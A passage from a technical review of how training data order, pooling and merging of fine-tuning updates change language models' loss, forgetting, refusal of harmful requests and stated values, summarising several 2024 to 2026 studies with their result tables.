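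### Predicting the better order

Sweeney turns the bracket into a prediction by choosing a target, which is the loss $L_E$ on some third set of data. To leading order, the two orders differ on the target by

$$L_E(\theta_{AB}) - L_E(\theta_{BA}) \approx \eta^2\, g_E \cdot (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

If the right-hand side is negative, training on A first should give the lower loss on E. For pairs, the method evaluates $g_E$ at the point where the merged step would end, since both orders finish close to it. The method doesn't need to build a Hessian, which would be far too large to store, because software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector directly, in about twice the time of one gradient.

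Sweeney tested the prediction by training on the same batches in both orders and checking which order gave the lower loss on the target. Random guessing would be right half the time. The method computed its score once, at the starting weights, regardless of how many steps followed. The SFT and DPO trials used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A separate set of 1,020 trials trained Llama-3.2-1B to predict text from different domains, such as legal documents and programming code.

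| Steps on each source | SFT | DPO | Llama, text domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| 5 | – | – | 94.3% |
| 10 | – | – | 89.4% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| 50 | – | – | 65.3% |

A rule that takes less compute is to train last on whichever source has the gradient better aligned with the target's. It was right in 77.5 percent of 204 Llama trials, compared with 93.6 percent for the bracket, so the curvature adds useful information.

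These percentages reflect only the sign of the difference, which was often tiny. In the Llama trials, the average difference in loss between the two orders was about 0.0003 at a learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate also had to be large enough for the effect to stand out from noise. For Qwen on text domains, accuracy was 87.7 percent at the chosen rate of about 0.002 but 56.2 percent at 0.0003. The low accuracy at the smaller rate is not a problem for a laboratory looking for updates to swap, because either order will do when the difference is too small to measure.

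A more serious limitation is that training in the main language-model experiments changed only two kinds of weight matrix in the final layer, or 1 to 2 percent of the model. The bracket covered the same weights. When Sweeney extended this to the last eight layers of the Llama model, accuracy was 80.9 percent. When a stream updates every weight, one batch can alter another's gradient in many more ways.

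The method scales well to many sources. Hessians are symmetric, so $g_E \cdot H_B g_A$ equals $(H_B g_E)\cdot g_A$. If all pairs use the target gradient at the starting weights, one Hessian product per source is therefore enough to score every pair. For 432 updates, 432 gradients and 432 Hessian products would cover all 93,096 pairs. Sweeney used this version to order 85 programming languages for a model that would be tested on Python. With one step per language, the order ranked in the 99th percentile of 500 random orders. With ten languages and five steps on each, the order ranked in the 86th percentile.

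*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) predicts how much each token in the model's output contributes to the gap. The method calculates the bracket's effect on the scores that the model gives each token, then divides the predicted difference in loss among the tokens. In Qwen-3-4B, reducing the weight of the ten tokens with the largest predicted shares closed a median of 32 percent of the measured gap. Doing the same to equally frequent tokens with near-zero scores had almost no effect. A laboratory could use these predictions to see whether swapping two batches would mostly affect words typical of refusals, though a refusal depends on more than its wording.

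Across four language models, the bracket also correctly identified, in 92 percent of cases, which of two models had trained on A first. This required knowing both sources, and each model had taken only one small step on each. The signal faded with further training, which is mildly encouraging for reordering early updates, but the difference between the models may have changed direction rather than disappeared. In a reinforcement-learning test, a bracket computed on one set of model-written answers did not carry over to a separately sampled set, so a score computed from logs may be of little use for a live stream.

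### Optimizers that keep running averages

The accuracies in the table all come from plain gradient steps. When the Llama model was trained with AdamW instead, the same score did little better than guessing. It was correct in 47.7 percent of trials after five steps per source, 57.1 percent after twenty and 46.7 percent after fifty.

*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) attributes an order effect to the running average of gradients that some optimizers keep. Each gradient enters the average at a fraction of its size and continues to act in later steps. With an averaging constant of 0.9 and a window of 16 steps, the first gradient has had 81.5 percent of its full effect by the end of the window, and the last has had 10 percent. The position of a batch therefore changes how much it counts, even if the loss has no curvature. The resulting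 gap between orders is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, whereas with plain steps it is proportional to $\eta^2$. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the gap only ten times smaller with a running average, but about 100 times smaller with plain steps. Measurements on Pythia-1B fit this closely, with exponents of 1.00 for the running average and 1.99 for plain steps.

The effect can reverse the direction of the gap. In the one-weight example, plain steps on A and then B end at −0.01, slightly on B's side. With a running average that starts at zero and retains 0.9 of its value at each step, the same two steps end at +0.009, on A's side, because A's gradient has had longer to act. This may partly explain why a score derived for plain steps did so poorly with AdamW.

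If training continues with the same running average, later steps apply most of what remains of the last gradients. The effect should therefore matter most when the developer releases a model or resets the optimizer, and a stream of 432 short updates with a reset after each one has 432 such points. In Sweeney's analysis, the resulting shifts can add up in proportion to the number of updates if every update has the same internal order, such as coding before refusals, but they grow only with the square root of that number if the developer reshuffles each update independently. After 432 updates, the total drift would be 432 times the shift from one update in the first case and about 21 times in the second, provided the approximation remains valid throughout.

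Shuffling alone can also decide a close comparison. Sweeney trained a small Llama model with a low-rank adapter on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random orders of each. At the highest learning rate, the test loss varied across orders with a standard deviation of 0.0042, while the mixtures differed by 0.0013 on average. Comparing one run of each made the worse mixture look better 44 percent of the time. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 170 runs of each mixture, according to Sweeney's formula. A laboratory that estimates its retraining floor should therefore vary the data order along with any other source of randomness.

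### Forgetting as an order effect

Dherin became interested in the bracket because of catastrophic forgetting. Dherin described two successive gradient steps as a continuous path and found that this path lowers both losses and also tends toward flat regions, where gradients are small. The bracket is a separate term, and the only one of its size that can counteract this tendency. Dherin conjectured that a non-zero bracket might therefore contribute to forgetting, but ran no experiments.

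Kwapong (2026) tested the conjecture in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* by training small networks on pairs of two-class image tasks, one task after the other, with plain gradient steps. The rise in loss on the first task, A, while the network learned B had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 1.00 with the difference in A's loss between the two orders.

Kwapong points out that this result is close to true by construction, so it is weaker support than it sounds. A network that learns A last ends near A's minimum, so the difference between the orders is mostly the forgetting that B causes when it comes second. Likewise, in the one-weight example with blocks of ten steps, forgetting raises the loss on A by 0.95, and that loss differs by 0.85 between the two orders.

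The harder test was to predict forgetting at the end of training on B from the bracket at the start, without access to A's data. When training on A finished, Kwapong stored the weights, the gradient on A and the 20 strongest directions of curvature, which were enough to estimate the bracket during about the first 5 percent of training on B. Kwapong compared the bracket with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which multiplies the squared movement of each weight by an estimate of its importance to the old task, and with the results of retesting the network on A's data at the same early stage. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the final amount of forgetting.

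| Old task | Forgetting | Stored bracket | EWC penalty | Testing on old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | slow | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| clothing | slow | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| photographs, pretrained features | slow | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| digits | fast | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| clothing | fast | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| photographs, pretrained features | fast | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| photographs, half learned | slow | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
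| photographs, half learned | fast | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

In the slow setting, well-learned tasks lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy on average, and the stored bracket beat the EWC penalty on all three datasets. In the fast setting, they lost 19 to 35 points, and the weights soon moved so far that the stored description of A no longer applied. Storing 50 or 100 directions instead of 20 hardly helped.

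The bracket failed completely for a small network that had reached only 78 percent accuracy on the old tasks. In the slow setting, the gradient on A at the end of training on A was still 94 percent as large as the gradient on B, compared with 4 to 7 percent for well-learned tasks. Training on B could therefore raise the loss on A by moving the weights back up the slope of A's loss, an effect that doesn't depend on curvature.

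This matters for an update stream because a model that takes one or a few steps on each batch of feedback never comes close to the minimum for that batch, so most recent feedback is only partly learned. The original safety training is more likely to be well learned, and if small updates wear it down gradually, that matches the case in which the bracket worked. The bracket may therefore be better at warning of slow damage to old refusals than at showing how one week's feedback affects the previous week's.

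Even there, a laboratory that still has its safety prompts can test the model on them directly, which is simpler. The bracket beat this method on one dataset and roughly matched it on the others, perhaps because 20 steps of slow forgetting hardly change the loss. The bracket's stored summary also takes up 22 times as much space as the model's weights. In sequences of five tasks with slow forgetting, the bracket still beat EWC on two of the three datasets, but a direct estimate of the rise in A's loss, made from the same summary, beat both on two datasets.

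### Choosing which updates to exchange

A laboratory with the log of a finished stream could use these results to choose candidates for reordering with little compute. It could use the loss on a fixed set of correct refusals and correct answers as the target, score every pair of updates, and swap only neighbours whose predicted effect is well below the retraining floor. Sweeney suggests using a protected ability as the target, but did not try this with refusals.

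To group many updates, the laboratory would have to add up the predicted effects of all the exchanges involved. It should also recompute the scores at saved checkpoints along the stream, because the bracket changes as the weights move. After 50 steps on each source, a score computed at the starting weights was right less than two-thirds of the time.

A large score is a good reason not to swap two updates, but a small score is weaker evidence that swapping them is safe. The score leaves out the effect of the optimizer's running averages, which at low learning rates is likely to be larger than the effect it captures. The target is also an average loss, which can hide changes in what the model refuses. Experiments that measure refusals directly are a much better test of a proposed order, and the score can help decide which orders to test this way.

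### The claim that order carries its own signal

*The Order Is The Message* argues that data order is a source of information as well as the error discussed so far. It starts from the same expansion, in which a step on A adds the term $-\eta H_B g_A$ to the gradient on B. This term depends on A. It averages out over time if its direction is random, but the model can learn from it if it keeps pointing the same way.

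In its main measurement, *The Order Is The Message* compares one pass through the data in its actual order with three passes in random orders, all starting from the same weights. It defines the average gradient over the three random passes as the direction due to content, and attributes to order the part of the actual gradient perpendicular to that direction. By this measure, order accounts for about 85 percent of the gradient in each pass.

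The figure was between 83 and 89 percent for all four orderings in the study, including one that solved the task, one that reshuffled on every pass and did not solve it, and one that learned nothing, so it cannot distinguish useful information from noise, as the paper acknowledges. Reordering also changes which examples share a batch, and the network used dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Both could add to the perpendicular part. In the study of optimizer memory, Sweeney adds that a large share of the gradient at each step need not produce a large difference at the end of training.

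The better evidence is what the networks learned. The task was addition modulo 9,973, and one of the fixed orders sorted the examples using steps of 99. Networks trained in this order represented numbers with a wave of frequency 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. No single example contains the number 99, and the same frequency appeared in all six runs despite different starting weights and examples, so a repeated order can evidently leave a specific trace in a network.

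How much this helps learning in general is less clear. The comparison used a single reshuffled run, which failed to solve the task. In an easier version of the task, where training covered 26.5 percent of all possible problems instead of 0.3 percent, reshuffled runs also succeeded, and fixed orders saved at most about a third of the training time. The fixed orders also kept the same examples together in each batch throughout training. The study did not separate the effect of order from the effect of batch composition, which could be done by shuffling the sequence of batches while keeping each batch intact.

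An update stream can also repeat a pattern, for instance if the developer's software always places coding examples before refusals. *The Order Is The Message* warns that checking individual examples cannot reveal the influence of their order, and recommends that an independent process randomise the order whenever another model selects the training data.

Condensing updates can make the effect of a repeated data order much stronger. If the laboratory pools 22 updates and then sorts the data by topic, each block becomes 22 times as long. In the one-weight example, the order gap grows almost in proportion to block length until the blocks are long enough to bring the weight close to each block's minimum. Keeping the original short blocks in their original order within each condensed update avoids this and still reduces the number of releases and rounds of testing.

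## What order and pooling did to refusal and values in experiments

The bracket predicts small differences in loss, but a model's refusals can change a lot while its loss hardly moves. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) directly measured how order affects harmful answers. The study fine-tuned two open chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks (writing Python code, summarising German texts and answering science questions) in all six possible orders.

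Each task was one update of 936 gradient steps on 5,000 examples, with its own learning-rate warm-up and cosine decay. For each update, the researchers trained a new low-rank adapter of rank 16 and merged it into the weights before starting the next update.

### Six orders of three harmless tasks

After each update, the model answered 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and another model judged the answers. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the tested model carries out. Before training, it was 52.1 percent for Mistral and 5.8 percent for Llama. The table gives the percentage after each of the three updates.

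| Order of training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| code, summaries, questions | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
| summaries, code, questions | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
| code, questions, summaries | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
| questions, code, summaries | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |
| summaries, questions, code | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
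| questions, summaries, code | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |

Training on the three tasks made the models carry out more harmful requests in every order, although all three tasks were harmless. The final share of harmful requests carried out ranged from 57.9 to 76.2 percent for Mistral and from 19.6 to 52.1 percent for Llama, and was highest when science questions came last. For Llama, the highest and lowest results differed by 78 of the 240 requests, even though the training examples were the same.

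The effect of an update depended heavily on what came before it. Code training raised Llama's rate from 5.8 to 30.4 percent when it came first, but lowered it from 38.8 to 24.6 percent when it followed summaries and questions. With this kind of training, a laboratory can't measure the effect of each update on the original model and add up the results. (The fall need not mean more refusals. A model fresh from code training may simply answer too badly for the judge to count the answer as harmful.)

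The last task accounts for 91 percent of the variance between orders in Llama and 61 percent in Mistral. With six orders paired by their last task, chance alone would account for 40 percent on average, so the pattern is much clearer in Llama. It suggests that the end of a stream needs the most care. A laboratory could merge the early updates and keep the last ones small and in their original order. But the order of the earlier tasks matters too, since Mistral's two orders that ended with summaries differ by 11 points.

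Random variation between runs is probably too small to explain these gaps. The researchers repeated one order, code then summaries then questions, with three random seeds. The final rate had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, compared with 7.4 and 12.2 across the six orders. Other orders may vary more between seeds. With another seed, Mistral's average rate was 66.9 percent when code came last, compared with 62.5 percent in the runs above. Putting questions last still gave the highest average and putting code last the lowest, but the gap between them shrank from 13 points to 8.

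Ordinary tests of ability would have missed most of this. The final coding score had a standard deviation of only about 1 point out of 100 across orders in both models. A laboratory that checked its condensed run only on coding could find a near-perfect match even if the run was tens of points off on harmful requests.

### One update or three

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained both models on code alone, in three updates of 312 steps each, using 5,000 examples in total. The orders that begin with code use the same number of examples, apparently the same ones, in a single update of 936 steps. The paper doesn't compare the two, but doing so gives a small test of condensing with a *k* of 3 and the same total number of gradient steps.

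| Attack success rate | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| after three updates on code | 69.6% | 28.7% |
| after one update on code | 59.2% | 30.4% |

For Llama, the difference between the two results is within seed variation. For Mistral, the single update produced less than half of the increase that three updates did, so the condensed run would have made the model look safer than it was. The cause could be that three updates raise the learning rate to its peak three times, restart the optimizer three times, or add three adapters together into a change of rank up to 48. The Mistral gap is tentative evidence because there was only one run of each kind, but it is eight times the standard deviation between seeds in the other experiment, and repeating the comparison would take little compute.

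In some of the paper's runs, the researchers mixed 500 safety examples into each task, which raised the number of gradient steps per task from 936 to 1,032. To check whether the extra steps mattered by themselves, they ran a control with 1,032 steps in which the safety examples took up space in the batches but did not count towards the loss. Unlike the original runs, the control did not group examples of similar length into the same batch.

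With 10 percent more steps, each on slightly fewer examples, the attack success rate averaged over three orders rose by only 1.6 points for Mistral and 3.3 for Llama. This is weak evidence about merging 10 or 22 updates, because it corresponds to a *k* of only 1.1. The control also changed the number of steps and the batching together, so their effects could have partly cancelled.

The average also hides larger changes. The standard deviation across Llama's three orders fell from 16.8 to 10.8 points, so the result for at least one order must have changed by more than 5 points. The effect of even this small change in procedure may therefore depend on the order.

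### Replay of safety examples

The 500 safety examples were 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that look harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared three ways of replaying them during every task. The model learned from written answers, which were refusals for the harmful requests and helpful replies for the harmless ones, or it learned to match the original model's output probabilities on the same examples (called distillation), or it did both. The table gives averages over three orders, with the standard deviation across orders for the attack success rate. "Harmless refused" is the share of difficult but harmless requests in the OR-Bench test that the model refused.

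| Training | Mistral, attacks | Mistral, harmless refused | Llama, attacks | Llama, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| no replay | 69.6 ± 10.1% | 3.9% | 38.3 ± 16.8% | 11.1% |
| written answers | 1.0 ± 0.9% | 66.4% | 1.2 ± 0.4% | 77.2% |
| distillation | 46.7 ± 3.8% | 18.1% | 4.9 ± 1.7% | 74.9% |
| both | 7.1 ± 1.1% | 60.5% | 1.4 ± 0.6% | 72.3% |

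Replay greatly reduced the differences between orders. When the researchers combined both methods and ran all six orders, the final attack success rate was between 6.2 and 8.8 percent for Mistral and between 0.8 and 2.1 percent for Llama.

This agreement is partly because rates close to zero have little room to differ. Refusals of harmless requests had more room to vary, and on that measure Mistral's six orders with combined replay ended between 56.0 and 67.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with 1.6 without replay. Replay therefore shifted some of the order effect to this measure.

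Distillation on Mistral is better evidence that replay reduces order effects. It left the attack success rate near 47 percent, far from either end of the scale, and still cut the standard deviation across orders from 10.1 to 3.8 points. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by only 5 points over the original model, whereas training on written answers raised them by 53. But distillation also preserves the original model's faults, so Mistral continued to carry out almost half of the harmful requests.

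The mixture of examples matters too. In two Mistral orders, the researchers used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests instead of 350 harmful and 150 harmless ones. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 11 and 15 points, and the attack success rate rose by 6 points in one order and 1 in the other.

Replay can make a stream easier to condense only if the developer also uses it to train the deployed model. A developer that added replay only to the condensed run would get a much safer model than the one it wanted to predict. If the developer uses replay in both, the condensed run should keep the same replay examples, the same proportion of them in each batch and the same way of learning from them.

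Roth and colleagues found the best balance between new and old abilities in their image-and-text model when 90 percent of the training data came from earlier updates and 10 percent from the current one. With so much replay, every update is close to a random sample of the whole stream so far. This should make order and merging matter less, but it requires processing ten times as much data as the new feedback alone.

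Two models can differ from the original by about the same amount on an internal measure of refusal and still behave very differently, so a laboratory can't rely on that measure alone to check whether two runs match. Earlier research had found that refusal depends strongly on one direction in a model's internal activity, the average difference between its activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. In Mistral, this direction turned by about the same amount without replay (a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the original) as with replay of written answers (0.72). Yet the models trained without replay carried out 69.6 percent of harmful requests, while those trained with it carried out 1.0 percent.

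### Preference training in different orders

Order mattered much less in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2026), by Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues. They wanted to know how much each source of preference data contributes to a model. This normally requires training on every combination of sources, which would take 511 runs for nine sources. They looked for a way to work out the result of any combination from nine runs, one on each source.

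Their argument applies to DPO and related methods, when each source's training uses the current model as its reference. The loss then depends only on how much training changes the log-probabilities of the answers relative to that reference. If training on source $i$ reaches its exact optimum, it therefore makes the same change $f_i$ from any starting model. After training on a set of sources $S$, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

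$$\pi_S(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\sum_{i \in S} f_i(x, y)\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. A sum is the same in any order, so the final model is too. This doesn't contradict the order gap for gradient steps, which describes training that stops before it reaches an optimum.

Real training also stops early, so Tamine and colleagues tested the prediction on four models ranging from 135 million to about 4 billion parameters. They trained with IPO, a variant of DPO, on three, six or nine sources in three different orders. They then compared how strongly each model favoured the better answer in 512 held-out pairs. The average difference between two orders was at most twice the retraining floor. Two of the models gave similar results with DPO.

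They also compared training on one source after another with pooling all the sources in a single run, though only on the smallest model.

| Sources | Difference between pooled and sequential, relative to the retraining floor | Pairs that the two models rank differently |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.28 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.43 | 3.0% |

These differences are small but not zero, and they grow with the number of sources. If the effects of pooling and retraining add up like independent errors, a ratio of 1.43 means pooling shifted the scores by about as much as retraining did. The experiment used at most nine sources, far fewer than 432 updates.

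The theory doesn't guarantee that pooling works, and pooling can fail badly when many updates contain the same preference. IPO trains toward a fixed increase in the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, which is 5 at the setting used in these experiments (β = 0.1). If twelve successive updates contain the same pair and each uses the latest model as its reference, the target increases add up to 60. A pooled run that uses the original model as its reference has a target of only 5. Dividing β by 12 would correct this case but push a preference that appears in only one update twelve times too far. Feedback on a deployed model probably contains many repeated complaints, whereas the nine sources mostly covered different prompts.

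The formula suggests another way to save time. A laboratory with a log of preference data could train a separate copy of the original model on each update, in parallel, and add up the changes in log-probability. In the experiments, these sums also stayed within twice the retraining floor of the sequentially trained models. The laboratory could use them to predict whether the final model would favour a given refusal over a given helpful answer. However, the method only scores existing answers and does not produce a model that can write new ones.

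Results from Roth and colleagues also suggest that order can matter little. As the section on schedules described, four different orders of 20 updates brought their model to similar final accuracy, but most updates in those orders mixed images from many datasets. When each update instead contained whole datasets, performance rose and fell much more along the way, and the model kept less of its original ability (about 62.8 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for the random order). Sorting feedback by topic makes a mixed stream more like this harder case.

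### Orders that end with safety training

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3 model on preference data for harmlessness and for helpfulness, testing both orders. Their method protects earlier training by restricting each new update to directions in weight space that hardly affect what the model learned before.

| Order | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
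|---|---|---|---|
| harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.07% | 71.12% | 79.59 |
| helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.69% | 61.87% | 77.27 |

The researchers conclude from the averages that their method is robust to order, but the separate scores changed more. Training on harmlessness last raised the share of harmless answers by almost 5 points and cut the helpfulness win rate by more than 9. The average moved by only 2 points because these changes partly cancelled. A laboratory that used such an average to compare a condensed run with its reference run could overlook a substantial change in the model's behaviour.

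Ordinary DPO preserved the effects of earlier training much less well than *OrthAlign*. With DPO, the share of harmless answers fell from 90.4 percent after training on harmlessness alone to 66.5 percent after subsequent training on helpfulness, and to 52.7 percent after a third stage on truthfulness. With *OrthAlign*, the share was 88.1 percent after two stages and 87.3 percent after three.

According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Ung and colleagues trained models on a task and on safety data in both orders, and found that safety suffered more when the task came last (*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, 2024). This fits the results of Lin and colleagues, whose models scored higher on each quality when the training for it came last.

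The risk in condensing is collecting the safety-related feedback into one block. In the grouped run of the example stream, all six batches about refusals come at the end. The grouped run will probably end up refusing more than the reference run if these batches mostly teach the model to refuse, and less if they mostly reward it for answering. Spreading the refusal batches through the condensed run as they were in the original stream avoids both errors.

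### Which updates set a model's values

A laboratory might also want to preserve tendencies other than refusal. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that models take on contested topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each position.

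The experiments applied SFT to four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using one of two datasets. Both datasets changed the models' positions, often very early in training, but in different ways. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. The change was nearly complete after 9 percent of the steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

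Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO, to the standard UltraFeedback dataset. They concluded that this stage rarely changes the values that SFT set. The table shows the change in the probability of a supporting answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

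The changes with DPO are small, but the largest changes with SimPO are not. SimPO's increase of 0.18 on immigration is greater than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca produced in the 3-billion-parameter model. The same data also had very different effects under different methods, so a condensed run should use the developer's method.

The researchers attribute the small changes to the data. In UltraFeedback, the preferred and rejected answers usually express nearly the same values, so training on them does little to shift the model's values. When the researchers built pairs whose answers did differ in values, preference training reshaped the models' values, and the outcome again depended on the method.

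This suggests that a laboratory could choose which updates to merge by classifying the answers in each preference update and counting the pairs in which the two answers take different positions, or in which one refuses and the other complies. Updates with few such pairs are better candidates for merging, while those with many should stay small and keep their place in the order. Updates that use SFT need more caution, especially when they introduce a new kind of data. The 9 percent of training in which the Llama model changed its position would be less than two steps in a condensed run of 20, so the laboratory should keep the first steps on new data small and merge the later ones.

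This advice has two limits. In the study, SFT always came before preference training, so SFT's large effect may come partly from being first. A deployed model has also already been through both stages, so another round of SFT might change it less.

The count of differing pairs could also miss damage to refusals. Lin and colleagues also drew their helpfulness data from UltraFeedback, and after DPO on it, their model's share of harmless answers fell from 90.4 to 66.5 percent. The model had just learned to be harmless from other preference data and may have lost this easily. Preference data that does not change a model's opinions on immigration can evidently still weaken its safety training.

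### Why the findings differ

Data order changed the attack success rate by up to 32 points in one set of experiments and had little effect in others. The experiments differ in several ways, and only some of the possible explanations for the different results have direct support.

Replay has the best support. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same models, tasks and orders with and without it, and the differences in attack success were smaller with replay. Replay could also explain why models trained in different orders ended so close together in the image-and-text experiments. But Roth and colleagues compared the orders only with replay, so their results can't show how far apart the models would have ended without it.

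The choice of measure also matters. In the six-order experiment, the same models differed greatly on harmful requests and hardly at all on coding. Tamine and colleagues measured how models rank pairs of ordinary answers, which may be closer to the coding score than to a test of refusals. Their results don't show whether their models would also agree on harmful requests.

Similarity between the updates is a plausible explanation with partial support. The three tasks in the six-order experiment had little in common, while the nine preference sources all taught the model to give better answers to general questions. In the image-and-text model, updates made of whole datasets did worse than mixed updates, which fits this explanation, but that experiment measured accuracy rather than refusal or values.

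The training method probably contributes too, because the theory of order independence covers preference training but not SFT. It can't be the whole explanation, though, since the two orders in *OrthAlign* gave different results with preference data. *OrthAlign* protects whatever the model learned first, which may make order matter. None of these papers includes a direct test, which would train one model on the same data in several orders, once with SFT on the preferred answers and once with DPO.

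Model size is the explanation with the least support. The preference experiments used smaller models than the six-order experiment, but the results within each are hard to reconcile with a simple effect of size. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran the six orders on Gemma-2-9B, which is only slightly larger than Llama-3-8B. Its final attack success rates ranged from 5.8 to 15.4 percent, less than a third of Llama's range. Order can therefore affect two models of similar size very differently, so a laboratory would have to measure its effect on its own model.

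## When models that behave alike respond differently to further training

The previous section compared data orders only up to the end of training. Two models that behave alike at that point can still respond differently to the next update. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, set out to produce such a pair.

### Models that matched until the next stage

One experiment made six copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, taken after 49 billion tokens of training. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens from one of six sources: web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six copies then had the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which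 taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

After SFT, the web model and the safety model were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The web model refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety model 88.2 percent. DPO on helpfulness data then lowered the web model's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety model's by 24.0, averaged over three test sets and three seeds. This left the safety model's refusal rate about 7 points higher than the web model's.

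Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach both models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59 percent accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web model and by only 6.1 in the safety model. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

They also trained two models on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each model lost during DPO.

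| Last pretraining before SFT | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing added | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |
| filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

The two orders differ by 15 points on average, even with identical data. Training on an equal amount of web text after the safety text removed the safety text's protection. If update streams behave similarly, later training will erase many of the hidden differences caused by condensing the early updates, but those caused by condensing the last updates will remain.

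The cause is unclear. The text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety model probably did more than memorise refusal phrases. In the one seed that Lu and colleagues checked, DPO changed the weights of both models by almost exactly the same amount, about 0.17 percent of their size, so comparing only the size of the changes would not have revealed the difference between the models.

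The result held in a second model, Pythia-1B, where the losses were 25.3 and 10.5 points, although the safety model started almost 5 points lower there. It's less clear that the remaining refusals made the OLMo model safer. The safety model also refused more harmless requests than the web model, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

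### What the effect of window size suggests for small updates

The protection shrank when the 500 million tokens made up a smaller share of the model's training. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison from later checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, at 504 billion and 4 trillion tokens, so that the window fell from about 1 percent of prior training to 0.1 and then 0.0125 percent. The amount of refusal that the safety text saved fell from 9.1 points to 3.0 and then to about 0.5. (The first figure is higher than the 8.2 points in the table because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.)

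The middle estimate has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it could easily be zero. The later checkpoints also refused almost everything on AdvBench even after DPO, so the safety text could make little difference. A second test avoided this problem by keeping the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shrinking the window. A window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none.

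Suppose a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens receives 432 updates of 2 billion tokens each. A single update is 0.02 percent of its prior training, close to the level at which the effect disappeared, but the whole stream is 8.6 percent. On this evidence, merging or swapping a few neighbouring updates should leave little hidden difference. Sorting the whole stream by topic is riskier because training could then end with a long uniform block, much like the windows in the experiment.

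Token counts are a rough guide, though, because fine-tuning can change behaviour far more per token than pretraining does. In this experiment, SFT on 100,000 examples made the models refuse nearly nine in ten harmful requests. The study varied only pretraining text, so a laboratory would have to measure the corresponding threshold for its own kind of feedback.

### Rebound and rehearsal priming

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of how earlier training can persist without showing in a model's behaviour. Let $S$ be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, such as a refusal of a harmful request. Let $a(y)$ be the share of its aligned answers that take the particular form $y$, and let $b(y)$ be the same for its other answers. In the simplest version of the theory, where each answer is a single token and training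 on one answer does not spill over to similar ones, a step of SFT towards a target distribution $p$ changes $S$ by

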